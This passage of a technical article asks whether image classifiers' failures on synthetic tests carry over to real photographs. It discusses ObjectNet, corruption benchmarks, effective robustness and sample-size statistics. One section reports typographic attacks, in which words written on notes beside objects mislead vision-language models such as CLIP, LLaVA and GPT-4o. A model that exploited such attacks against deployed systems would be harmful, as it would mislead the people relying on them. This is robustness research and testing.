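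Cropping removes the other objects, but it also makes the labelled object larger, because the network receives every picture at the same size. The test therefore does not show exactly what the second cause was. Painting everything outside the box grey would remove the other objects without changing the labelled object's size. The comparison with ImageNet is also still uneven, because Borji cropped only the ObjectNet photographs. Cropping ImageNet's photographs the same way might raise their scores too, which would widen the remaining gap.

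A smaller experiment suggests that ImageNet networks' limited training on cluttered pictures is only part of the problem. Borji took 1,000 photographs of ten kinds of object from MS COCO and trained three copies of ResNet-18 further on 700 of them. One copy trained on whole photographs, another on only the boxes around the objects, and the third on the objects cut out on a dark background. He tested each copy on the remaining 300 photographs, prepared in the same way as its training pictures. Their accuracies were 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. Isolating the object helped even though training and test pictures matched, but the difference between the last two copies is only about seven photographs.

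A later revision of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports that the BiT networks did clearly better on ObjectNet when they received only the contents of Borji's boxes. The effect therefore isn't limited to the six networks he tested.

#### What cropping did not explain

Borji calculated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores. Rotation, viewpoint and background are plausible causes of that remaining gap. But he also found wrong labels in the photographs, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and categories that are hard to tell apart, such as bath towels and bed sheets. He thought many of the objects would be hard for people to recognise too.

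That judgement rests on Borji's own inspection. Barbu and colleagues had reported that people were about 95% accurate, but those people named the objects they saw in a whole scene, which Borji points out is a different task from naming one cropped object. Measuring how much of the gap is a real weakness would require people and networks to label the same crops.

All the scores above come from networks introduced in 2019 or earlier. They are a useful example of a hidden cause, but the drop may be a different size in current networks.

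### A misleading word in three versions of the same photograph

Pasted words are a hand-made perturbation that is easy to stage, and they allow a much tighter comparison. Researchers call them typographic attacks. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, had nine people photograph objects with a sticky note beside them, each using a different phone. On the note was a handwritten English word unrelated to the object, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The 1,162 photographs show objects with 660 different labels and use 206 words, including some that matter to self-driving cars, such as "pedestrian". The team then made two edited versions of every photograph:

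- In the covered version, they painted over the word in the colour of the note.
- In the digital version, they put the same word back in a standard computer font, in the colour of the original ink.

The covered version is the reference condition, and it also controls for the effect of the note's paper, which is still in the photograph. The team edited only this version of the two, but the editing evidently did little harm, because most models classified almost all the covered photographs correctly.

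Each model chose between the object's label and the written word, so guessing would pick the object 50% of the time. The team tested 99 models that, like CLIP, score how well a picture matches a text, and 12 that can also write answers, which were given a multiple-choice question. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which selected models chose the object.

| Model | Covered | Handwritten | Digital |
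|---|---|---|---|
| *Matching models* | | | |
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), OpenAI | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION | 99.4 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| *Writing models* | | | |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
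| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Across the 99 matching models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and digital words lowered it by about 36. OpenAI's original CLIP models were among the worst, with accuracy falling well below 50%, so they usually chose the word over the object. Handwriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 3 points. The failure occurs in real photographs and in many networks, but its size varies widely. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

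Accuracy was also lower in photographs where the note took up more of the picture, so a study that used only small notes would have reported a milder weakness.

#### One architecture, ten training sets

The results also help to separate architecture from training data. Ten of the matching models are versions of ViT-B/16 that one team trained by the same general method on different collections of captioned web pictures. Their accuracy with handwritten words was:

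| Training set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, kept if the caption mentions an ImageNet category | 91.82 |
| CommonPool, kept if the picture resembles ImageNet's | 90.96 |
| CommonPool, basic filter | 90.09 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.72 |
| DataComp, large | 80.10 |
| CommonPool, LAION filter | 79.24 |
| CommonPool, CLIP filter | 71.15 |
| LAION, 2 billion pictures | 69.16 |
| LAION, 400 million pictures | 69.04 |
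| DataComp, extra large | 68.39 |

On the covered photographs, all ten scored between 97.6% and 99.1%, so they were about equally good at the task without the word. A different training set alone changed accuracy with the word by up to 23 points.

The model trained on pictures selected by the CLIP filter scored almost 18 points lower than the one trained on unfiltered pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on a weakness. The filter keeps a picture only if one of OpenAI's CLIP models judges that it matches its caption, and that CLIP model is itself easily misled by words, scoring 40.1% on the handwritten photographs. It probably gives high scores to pictures in which the words of the caption are visible, so a model trained on the pictures it selects gets more practice at relying on text.

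The amount of training is another possible cause. The first seven models in the table each processed about a billion pictures during training, while the last three processed roughly 13 billion or more. The amount of training cannot explain the differences among the first seven, whose scores range from 91.82% to 71.15%, but it may have contributed to the low scores of the last three.

A high score can also mean that a model has not learnt to read. Some smaller-scale versions of another architecture, ViT-B/32, scored only 88% to 91% on the covered photographs and about the same with a handwritten word, presumably because they could barely read it. GPT-4o reads well, so it must be robust for a different reason. A small paired effect therefore does not by itself show that a model can tell an object from a note about it.

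#### Does the weakness pass from one model to another?

Models that write answers about pictures usually contain an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model to use. All the LLaVA models in the table use the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scored 33.9% by itself. LLaVA 13B scored 58.0% and LLaVA 34B scored 84.9%. Westerhoff and colleagues infer that the encoder's weaknesses carry over to the full model and that a larger language model can partly make up for them.

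They tested the first part of this by building a smaller LLaVA with a different encoder, which had scored 74.8% by itself. This model got 45.5% of the handwritten photographs right, compared with 54.7% for the version with OpenAI's encoder. It also did worse on the covered photographs, but its paired effect was no smaller, at 44.2 points compared with 42.5. The more robust encoder had not made the combined model more robust. They tried only one small language model and did not tune the training, so the result may have more to do with how the parts fit together than with encoders in general. Still, researchers cannot assume that a writing model shares its encoder's failures to the same degree.

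Adding an instruction not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference to the writing models.

### Do digital words predict the effect of handwriting?

Average accuracies cannot show whether digital and handwritten words mislead a model on the same photographs. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore counted the outcomes of each pair. For the matching models that were more than 90% accurate on the covered photographs, the average numbers of photographs were:

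| | Digital word did not mislead | Digital word misled |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten word did not mislead | 648 | 154 |
| Handwritten word misled | 18 | 341 |

The numbers add up to 1,161 instead of 1,162 because of rounding. Digital words misled the models on 154 + 341 = 495 photographs, or about 43%. Handwritten words misled them on 18 + 341 = 359, or about 31%. Handwritten words also misled the models on 341 (69%) of the 495 photographs where digital words did.

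That 69% compares with 31% across all photographs. The handwritten word was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to mislead the models on a photograph where the digital word worked as on an average one. The highest possible ratio here is about 2.3, so the overlap is nearly as large as it could be. Where the digital word failed, the handwritten one misled the models only 3% of the time.

For the writing models, the average numbers were:

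| | Digital word did not mislead | Digital word misled |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten word did not mislead | 741 | 96 |
| Handwritten word misled | 124 | 201 |

The same calculations give a different picture:

| | Matching models | Writing models |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by the digital word | 43% | 26% |
| Misled by the handwritten word | 31% | 28% |
| Digital successes that also succeeded in handwriting | 69% | 68% |
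| Handwritten successes that also succeeded digitally | 95% | 62% |
| Same outcome for both words | 85% | 81% |

These percentages come from counts averaged over models, so they describe the groups and may be far off for any one model. The counts vary widely between models. For instance, the number of shared successes averages 341, with a standard deviation of 151.

#### How close is the resemblance?

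Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words closely resemble handwritten ones and are a reliable substitute for them in research. The evidence supports using digital words to test whether the weakness exists in photographs, or roughly which models have more of it. In the table of selected models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 perform best with either kind of word, and OpenAI's CLIP models perform worst. For matching models, a digital test also finds almost all the photographs on which handwriting would succeed.

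Digital words are a poorer guide to the size of the weakness. For the matching models, the average drop from the same reference condition was 36 points with digital words and 26 with handwritten ones, so the digital test overstates the drop by more than a third. Almost a third of the successes with digital words did not recur with handwritten ones. A uniform printed font may be easier for these models to read, but the experiment did not vary legibility separately.

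For the writing models, the two averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On average, a model was misled by only the digital word in 96 photographs and by only the handwritten word in 124. A digital test would miss 38% of the photographs in which the handwritten word misleads a model. It would also overstate Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by almost 13 points. A writing model that scores well on a digital test may therefore still be misled by handwriting.

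The comparison also makes the digital words as likely as possible to resemble real ones, because the object, room, light and paper are the same in both versions and only the lettering is artificial. Many earlier studies added words digitally to existing photographs, where nobody had placed a note. Those words could differ from real notes in size, position and lighting. The 69% figure doesn't measure the effect of those differences, or how well results from fully rendered scenes carry over.

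### Labelling photographs that already exist

The easiest option is to label the photographs in an existing benchmark for the factor of interest and compare accuracy across the factor's values. *Corner Cases* (2025) does something close to this for object size and position. For every ImageNet category, it calculates scores that measure how strongly the photographs favour objects of a certain size or objects near the centre.

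Nobody arranged the photographs for the test, so they are the kind that people really take. But the factor being tested often appears together with others that could also cause the failure. Most overturned buses have been in an accident, so the photograph may also show broken glass, emergency vehicles and bad weather. Labelling these too and comparing photographs that match on them would help, but it may be impossible to find a photograph of an overturned bus without signs of an accident.

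#### Missing coverage

The larger problem is often that the relevant photographs are missing. According to Barbu and colleagues, ImageNet shows objects with few rotations and from few viewpoints. Suppose that a network fails on renders of buses turned by more than 90 degrees, and researchers check this against 1,000 photographs of buses:

| Angle from upright | Photographs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
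| Under 15° | 950 | 874 (92%) |
| 15° to 45° | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| 45° to 90° | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Over 90° | 0 | – |

Overall accuracy is 91.7%, and accuracy hardly varies with angle in the range that contains nearly all the photographs. But the benchmark has no photographs from the range in which the failure occurred in renders, so these results cannot show that the failure is absent from natural images. Extrapolating from the well-covered angles to those past 90 degrees would not help, because a network can be stable up to some angle and then fail abruptly.

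A network can fail on every extreme photograph and still score well on a benchmark, because such photographs are rare. If 1% of the buses were overturned and the network got all of them wrong, its accuracy would fall from 92% to about 91%. The few extreme photographs in a benchmark may also be unusually easy, because people tend to share pictures in which the subject is recognisable, and benchmark labellers may discard the rest.

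Missing coverage weakens positive findings less than null ones. If the network does worse on the few tilted buses available, this is some evidence that the failure occurs in photographs, though another feature of those pictures could be responsible. Finding no effect supports only a claim about the settings that the photographs cover. The 5.2-point drop that Abbas and Deny found on filmed objects is limited in the same way, because most of those objects stayed upright.

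A benchmark built with prescribed changes can also miss failures, because it tests only the factors its designers thought to vary. ObjectNet varies rotation, background and viewpoint, but not position in the picture. *Corner Cases* describes how Taesiri and colleagues enlarged photographs from ObjectNet and ImageNet-A to several sizes and cropped them around many different points. Accuracy was highest for crops at the centre, which shows that most of the objects are there. A network that fails on objects near the edge could therefore do well on both benchmarks.

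Before using any benchmark in this way, researchers can count how many of its photographs match each setting at which the renders failed. Where photographs are missing, researchers have to take them. They can use objects that are easy to turn over, such as a toy bus instead of a real one, a chair or a teapot. Even a small set of staged photographs at the missing angles tests the failure more directly than thousands of photographs of upright objects.

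## Do scores on synthetic tests predict robustness to natural changes?

Staging photographs takes far more work than running a synthetic test, so it would help if a network's synthetic score predicted how well it copes with similar changes in photographs. The synthetic test might rank networks in the same order as a test on photographs would, which is enough for choosing the most robust one. It might also correctly estimate the size of the effect, which an engineer needs for predicting how often the chosen network will fail.

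### A correct ranking with the wrong size of effect

Suppose researchers turn objects over and measure the paired effect for four networks:

| Network | Paired effect in renders (points) | Paired effect in photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 6 |
| D | 40 | 8 |

The networks rank in the same order on renders and photographs, but the effect is five times as large in renders. Pearson's correlation *r*, the usual measure of agreement, does not reveal this difference because it measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 1.

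Anyone who knew the factor of five could correct for it, but measuring it requires photographs, and it might differ for other objects or another renderer. Westerhoff and colleagues' digital words had a milder version of this problem. Models ranked in much the same order on digital words as on handwriting, but the digital words lowered the matching models' accuracy more than handwriting did.

Most large comparisons of synthetic and natural tests use corruptions instead of rendered scenes. A corruption is a hand-made perturbation, such as noise, blur or artificial fog, that software applies to a whole photograph. The best-known collection, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds to ImageNet's photographs, each at five strengths.

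### Effective robustness

A network that is better at ordinary photographs is usually better at unusual ones too, which makes robustness hard to compare. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two networks. One scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on a different set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the different set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

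To separate robustness from general accuracy, they worked out how well a network should do on the new photographs given its ordinary accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. For 78 standard networks, trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, they plotted accuracy on the new photographs against accuracy on the ordinary test set. After they stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. The height of this line at an ordinary accuracy *x* is the baseline *β(x)*, and

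*effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − β(ordinary accuracy)*

Suppose the line predicts 68% for a network with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 80% for one with 90%. The first network in the example then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points. Comparing only the drops would miss that the expected drop also changes with ordinary accuracy, here from 12 points to 10.

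The real differences are much smaller. On ImageNetV2, the newer counterpart of ImageNet, the line predicts that EfficientNet-L2, one of the most robust networks in Abbas and Deny's pose tests, will lose 8.6 points. It lost 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

A training method can also raise effective robustness while making a network less accurate on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore calculate relative robustness, which is a network's accuracy on those photographs with the method minus its accuracy without it. For example, they found that versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist computed pixel patterns had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, but were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

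### Corruptions often failed to predict robustness on new photographs

Taori and colleagues then asked whether networks that resist synthetic changes also have high effective robustness on natural images. They left out the standard networks, which define the baseline, and correlated the two measures across the rest.

| Natural images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to computed pixel patterns |
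|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YouTube-BB | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Scores on synthetic corruptions had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The correlations were moderate for single video frames, perhaps because these are often blurred or heavily compressed, though the researchers leave the reason open. They conclude that robustness on current synthetic tests often carries over little or not at all to natural images. Training on much more data was the main exception to the lack of progress, but it did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

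The low correlation for ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence against synthetic tests than it appears. The gains that Taori and colleagues single out among accurate networks were only about 1 to 2 points, so the networks differed little in the robustness that the corruption scores were supposed to predict. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs, not photographs of fog or blur, so a test with artificial fog could predict performance in real fog very well without predicting performance on ImageNetV2.

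Scores on some individual corruptions were better predictors than the average score across all of them. Networks that were robust to changes in brightness or to Gaussian blur, which smooths an image evenly, tended to do better on new sets of photographs. But training networks on those same corruptions did not substantially improve their effective robustness on the new photographs. The correlation evidently came from something else about the networks, so an engineer could not have used it to choose a training method.

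### Real blur and other natural changes

A fairer test compares a corruption with the natural change it imitates. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for blur in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), using 1,000 blurry photographs of objects from 100 ImageNet categories. They found the photographs by searching Flickr for category names with the word "blurry", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a later account of the work.

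Every method that reduced errors on ImageNet-C also reduced them on the blurry photographs. The supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that the networks ranked similarly on real blur and on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs. The network with the lowest error rate was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which both distort the training pictures artificially, so training on synthetic changes can help with a natural one.

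The comparison used error rates without subtracting what each network's ordinary accuracy would predict, so some of the agreement could come from some networks being better at recognising objects in general. Taori and colleagues made this correction for the same combination of methods on another of the new test sets, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic depictions of objects. The corrected score, called effective robustness, was 11.2 points, so general accuracy does not explain the combination's success there. Because ImageNet-R is not a collection of ordinary photographs, this result may not hold for blur.

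The same training methods did not help with some other natural changes. In a table described in the supplement as highly simplified, distorting the training pictures in varied ways helped on ImageNet-C, real blur and ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A, pictures of clothing that vary in camera viewpoint, or street photographs of shopfronts from different places. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that some methods consistently help when textures and fine detail change, but that none they tested helps with every kind of change. These results give little reason to expect that robustness to blur predicts robustness to an unusual pose.

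### Choosing corruptions that predict better

A synthetic test could also predict robustness to natural changes poorly because it counts the same weakness several times. If a test contains five kinds of noise and one change of colour, its average score mostly measures robustness to noise. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for a more balanced selection among 40 candidate corruptions.

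They first measured how much each pair of corruptions overlapped, by training one copy of a network on each. If training on blur makes a network 20 points more robust to blur, and training on noise makes it 10 points more robust to blur, then noise training provides half the benefit of blur training. The overlap score averages this fraction with the equivalent fraction for robustness to noise, and negative scores count as zero. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories, including spatial changes, blurs, lighting and colour.

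When the team tested 21 networks on each corruption, the drops in accuracy had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions from the same category but only 0.10 for two from different categories. A network's robustness to blur therefore poorly predicted its robustness to colour changes, even though both tests were synthetic and used the same photographs.

They then generated 1,000 corruption selections of each type and compared the networks' accuracy drops on each selection with their drops on five natural test sets. For selections of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from six. Taking three corruptions from each of the six categories raised it to 0.748. The correlation fell when substitutions made the categories unequal in size. Two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had lower averages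 of 0.702 and 0.650.

The new selections' higher overall average comes entirely from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, two of the five "natural" sets, which consist of artistic versions and drawings rather than photographs. On the other three sets (ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet), the new selections and both existing benchmarks all averaged about 0.77. The new selections did better on ImageNet-A but worse on ImageNetV2, where they reached 0.785 and the existing benchmarks reached 0.857 and 0.920.

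### Artificial weather and real weather on the road

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for driving scenes. The networks perform semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a picture as a category such as road, car or pedestrian. All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The paper lists 26 combinations of an image encoder and a segmentation method for Cityscapes, ranging from UNet (2015) to versions of InternImage (2023).

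The team applied the 15 kinds of corruption to Cityscapes pictures at the middle of the five strengths. For natural images, they used ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets in fog, rain or snow, or at night. Their main measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, such as "car", they divided the number of pixels labelled "car" in both the network's output and the correct answer by the number labelled "car" in at least one of them. They then averaged the results over all classes.

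| Measure | What it averages | Correlation between synthetic and real scores |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | Overlap with the correct area, by class | 0.759 |
| Mean class accuracy | Share of each class's pixels labelled correctly | 0.782–0.858 |
| Pixel accuracy | Share of all pixels labelled correctly | 0.688–0.767 |

The correlation for mIoU uses each network's average score over all the corruptions. It was slightly higher when the team used each network's score on the worst corruption instead. The measures can rank networks differently because large areas such as road and sky dominate pixel accuracy, while class averages give a few pedestrians as much weight as the whole road.

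With a correlation of 0.759, the synthetic scores are useful but imperfect predictors of the real ones. A linear fit to the synthetic scores accounts for about 58% of the variation in the real scores (0.759² ≈ 0.58), so two networks with similar synthetic scores could still differ noticeably in real bad weather. The correlations also do not show whether the corruptions lower the score as much as the weather does.

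#### Snow, fog and night

The results for individual conditions varied much more than the averages:

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The networks ranked in much the same order on artificial snow as on real snow, although the two look different to people. Scores on artificial fog predicted scores on real fog poorly. Scores on the frost corruption, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost on the image, predicted them better. A corruption's name and appearance are therefore not enough to tell which natural condition it predicts.

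Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the averages that researchers need not photograph such conditions, because synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute. But their own results for fog and night are a good reason to keep taking photographs. A network's score on artificial fog would have been little help in choosing one for foggy roads.

The ranking of classifiers can also change with the strength of a corruption, as Dünkel and colleagues found when they tested seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. A score averaged over all levels hides this. Agnihotri and colleagues used one strength because earlier work had found the weakest too weak and the strongest too strong, and they leave other strengths for later work.

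### How much comes from being better at everything?

If one network is a better classifier overall than another, it will probably score higher on images with artificial fog, real fog or no fog. Across many networks, scores on artificial and real fog will then correlate even if the artificial fog resembles nothing in nature.

Ordinary accuracy is often an excellent predictor of robustness to natural changes by itself. Among the standard networks of Taori and colleagues, it accounted for almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. *REALIS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for detectors of AI-generated images. Detectors that did well on unaltered images also tended to do well on altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores.) The order still changed in places. A retrained version of the detector UFD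 did worse than the detector DMID on unaltered images but better on altered ones, scoring 0.76 against 0.63 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Agnihotri and colleagues correlate the networks' scores in bad conditions without taking account of their scores in clear weather. The 0.759 could therefore come partly or mostly from general ability. A partial correlation would help to find out. It estimates how strongly two scores are related among networks with the same ordinary accuracy. Write *s* for the synthetic score, *n* for the score on natural images and *o* for ordinary accuracy. Then

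*partial correlation = (rₛₙ − rₛₒ · rₙₒ) / √((1 − rₛₒ²)(1 − rₙₒ²))*

Suppose scores on the synthetic test and scores under natural changes correlate at 0.76, and each correlates with ordinary accuracy at 0.85. The partial correlation, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is (0.76 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.14, so the synthetic test adds very little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts. If each correlated with ordinary accuracy at only 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.68, and the synthetic test would add a great deal. The published correlation of 0.759 is compatible with either case.

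Comparing accuracy drops instead of scores, as Laugros and colleagues did, does not remove the problem. Both drops are measured from the same ordinary accuracy, so they can correlate through arithmetic alone. Suppose that networks' accuracies on ordinary, corrupted and naturally changed images were unrelated and varied equally between networks. The synthetic and natural drops would still correlate at 0.5, because a higher ordinary accuracy increases both.

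Laugros and colleagues say that the networks they compared had similar ordinary accuracies, which would keep the effect of general ability small. But their networks range from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101 trained on far more images, so the accuracies may not have been that close. In their study, accuracy drops on existing corruption benchmarks correlated at 0.857 and 0.920 with drops on ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 after allowing for ordinary accuracy. Differences in general ability could help explain this gap, but the two studies also used different networks, so the difference in method may not account for all of it.

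Fifteen of the 21 networks in the Laugros study used a special architecture or training method, and the other six were their plain counterparts. As another check, researchers could compare each of the 15 with its counterpart to calculate how much the method changed the synthetic and natural scores, and then correlate the changes. If the synthetic test measures something specific, methods that help with artificial fog should help more with real fog than with, say, real darkness.

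### Networks trained on generated pictures

A network's errors on synthetic and real pictures can be closely related even when it has learnt only from synthetic ones. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. They used a model to caption each photograph and four image generators to produce 32,200 new pictures from the captions. They then trained 90 networks of 14 types, from simple convolutional networks to small transformers, on the generated pictures alone.

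Among 90 networks, those with fewer errors on newly generated pictures also had fewer errors on real photographs. For the best generator, Qwen-Image, synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error, a correlation of about 0.96. The test measured ordinary recognition, since it did not turn objects over or add fog. The networks also varied widely in design and size, so differences in general ability probably explain much of the correlation.

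The same team showed that this agreement is not guaranteed. They trained a network on generated pictures with correct labels and real photographs with wrong labels. It misclassified 99.25% of real photographs but at most 0.5% of generated pictures. This was possible because even generated pictures that people find realistic differ from photographs in ways a network can easily detect.

Odunlami and colleagues stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, but their mathematical argument explains why the possibility still matters. If the generator cannot produce some kinds of real pictures, no number of synthetic tests can limit the errors a sufficiently flexible network might make on them. Those errors can be bounded if the network's scores and the true probabilities of the labels change only gradually between similar pictures. The extra error on real pictures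 is then at most the share of them that are too far from any synthetic picture the network labels correctly. That share could be large for photographs of overturned buses if the generator draws only upright ones.

The team therefore calls synthetic error an unreliable proxy for real performance, despite the strong correlations, and recommends using real data to choose between networks. That seems right for safety, but given the correlations, synthetic error is probably still useful for discarding the weakest candidates early.

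### Why a correlation does not reveal a particular failure

Correlations across networks depend on the differences between networks, so they can miss a failure that all of them share. Suppose that turning buses over has these paired effects:

| Network | Renders (points) | Photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 39 |
| C | 41 | 38 |
| D | 39 | 41 |

Every network loses about 40 points on both renders and photographs, so the failure does occur in photographs. Yet the correlation between the two losses is −0.8, because networks that lose slightly more on renders happen to lose slightly less on photographs. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that renders are misleading, even though they give almost exactly the right effect size.

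A strong correlation between average scores on rotated renders and rotated photographs also doesn't show that a particular failure occurs in natural images. The correlation might come entirely from chairs and teapots, while the networks recognise real overturned buses without difficulty. Averaging over many corruptions hides more of these differences. The figure of 0.759 for driving scenes combines synthetic snow, which predicted performance in real snow well, with synthetic fog, which was a poor predictor for real fog, and neither result is evidence about overturned vehicles.

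Training a network on the synthetic change and testing it on the natural one gives stronger evidence that the two are related. Dünkel and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of their generated pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy improved on real photographs with similar changes and did not fall significantly on ImageNet. The generated pictures evidently helped the network handle natural changes, but this does not show that the original network failed on the same objects in the generated and real pictures.

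## How many networks, objects and photographs does a check need?

Abbas and Deny had 38 networks each classify 27,540 renders, for a total of more than a million classifications. But the renders show only 17 objects, including one jeep, one tank and one park bench. If that jeep is unusually hard to recognise upside down, rendering it another thousand times won't reveal this. Supporting a general claim about jeeps or about networks requires testing more of them.

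### Test objects are a sample

Psychologists had the same problem with words. Suppose an experimenter finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing more people makes it more certain that the difference holds for those 40 words. But the experimenter wants to conclude something about nouns and verbs in general, and another 20 of each might give a different result. Herbert Clark drew attention to this mistake in 1973, and psychologists call it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The words in an experiment are a sample of all those the experimenter could have chosen, as Schuurman (2011) explains in seminar slides.

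The mistake can produce many false findings. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to measure how often different analyses gave false findings, meaning effects that do not exist. In extreme cases, analyses that allowed for variation between people but not between words, or the reverse, could give them at least ten times as often as intended. With the usual limit of 5%, that means a false finding in at least half of the experiments.

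*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* compares two possible titles for the same brain-imaging study. One lists six words that produced different responses, and the other refers to nouns and verbs in general. Similarly, "Inception-v3 misclassifies these 30 3D models in most poses" and "image classifiers misclassify objects in strange poses" could describe the same experiment, but the second claim needs far more evidence.

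In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni extends the argument beyond words to tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample but rarely treat the other things they want to generalise over that way, so their measurements may not support their broad conclusions. In tests of image-recognition networks, those other things include the 3D models, the backgrounds, the renderer and the networks themselves.

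Sometimes the objects tested are the only ones of interest. A factory manager might want to know whether the factory's camera system recognises the 12 warning signs on the site. The right test would then be to run that system's network on thousands of pictures of those 12 signs.

### What each part of the sample contributes

Suppose that *I* networks each classify *J* objects, with *K* pairs of views per object, one upright and one overturned. The variance of the mean paired effect is

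*variance = σₙ²/I + σₒ²/J + σₙₒ²/(IJ) + σₑ²/(IJK)*

The four standard deviations describe different kinds of variation:

- *σₙ* is how much the paired effect varies between networks.
- *σₒ* is how much it varies between objects.
- *σₙₒ* is the interaction, meaning how much particular networks have trouble with particular objects when these are overturned.
- *σₑ* is the variation that remains between views of one object classified by one network.

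The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

The formula has the same structure as a formula in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) for experiments in which every participant responds to every item under both conditions. Here, networks replace participants and objects replace items. Some networks are better than others at everything, and some objects are easier in any position, but these differences cancel when each network is tested on the same object in both conditions. Researchers need at least two pairs of views per object to separate the interaction from the remaining variation.

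As an invented example, suppose the four standard deviations are 10, 15, 10 and 40 points. The first is roughly in line with the spread among Abbas and Deny's networks, whose accuracy drops ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The last is large because a single pair can score only 100 points for a loss, −100 for a gain or 0 for no change.

With one network, 30 objects and 1,000 pairs of views, the variance is

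*100/1 + 225/30 + 100/30 + 1,600/30,000 = 100 + 7.5 + 3.3 + 0.05 = 110.9*

and the standard error is about 10.5 points. Increasing the number of views to 10,000 reduces the last term from 0.05 to 0.005, which makes no visible difference.

| Networks | Objects | Pairs of views per object | Total comparisons | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 10,000 | 300,000 | 10.5 |
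| 1 | 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 3,000 | 4.3 |
| 38 | 17 | 1,000 | 646,000 | 4.0 |
| 38 | 100 | 10 | 38,000 | 2.2 |

Ten networks with 3,000 comparisons give a much better estimate than one network with 300,000. In the study with 38 networks and 17 objects, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the objects, which account for 13.2 of the total variance of 16.0, so adding networks would help little. Testing 100 objects would nearly halve the standard error.

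#### The same data support some claims better than others

The standard error also depends on the claim. With one network, 30 objects and 1,000 pairs of views, it would be:

| Claim about the average effect | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| On this network, for these 30 objects | 0.2 |
| On this network, for other objects of this sort | 3.3 |
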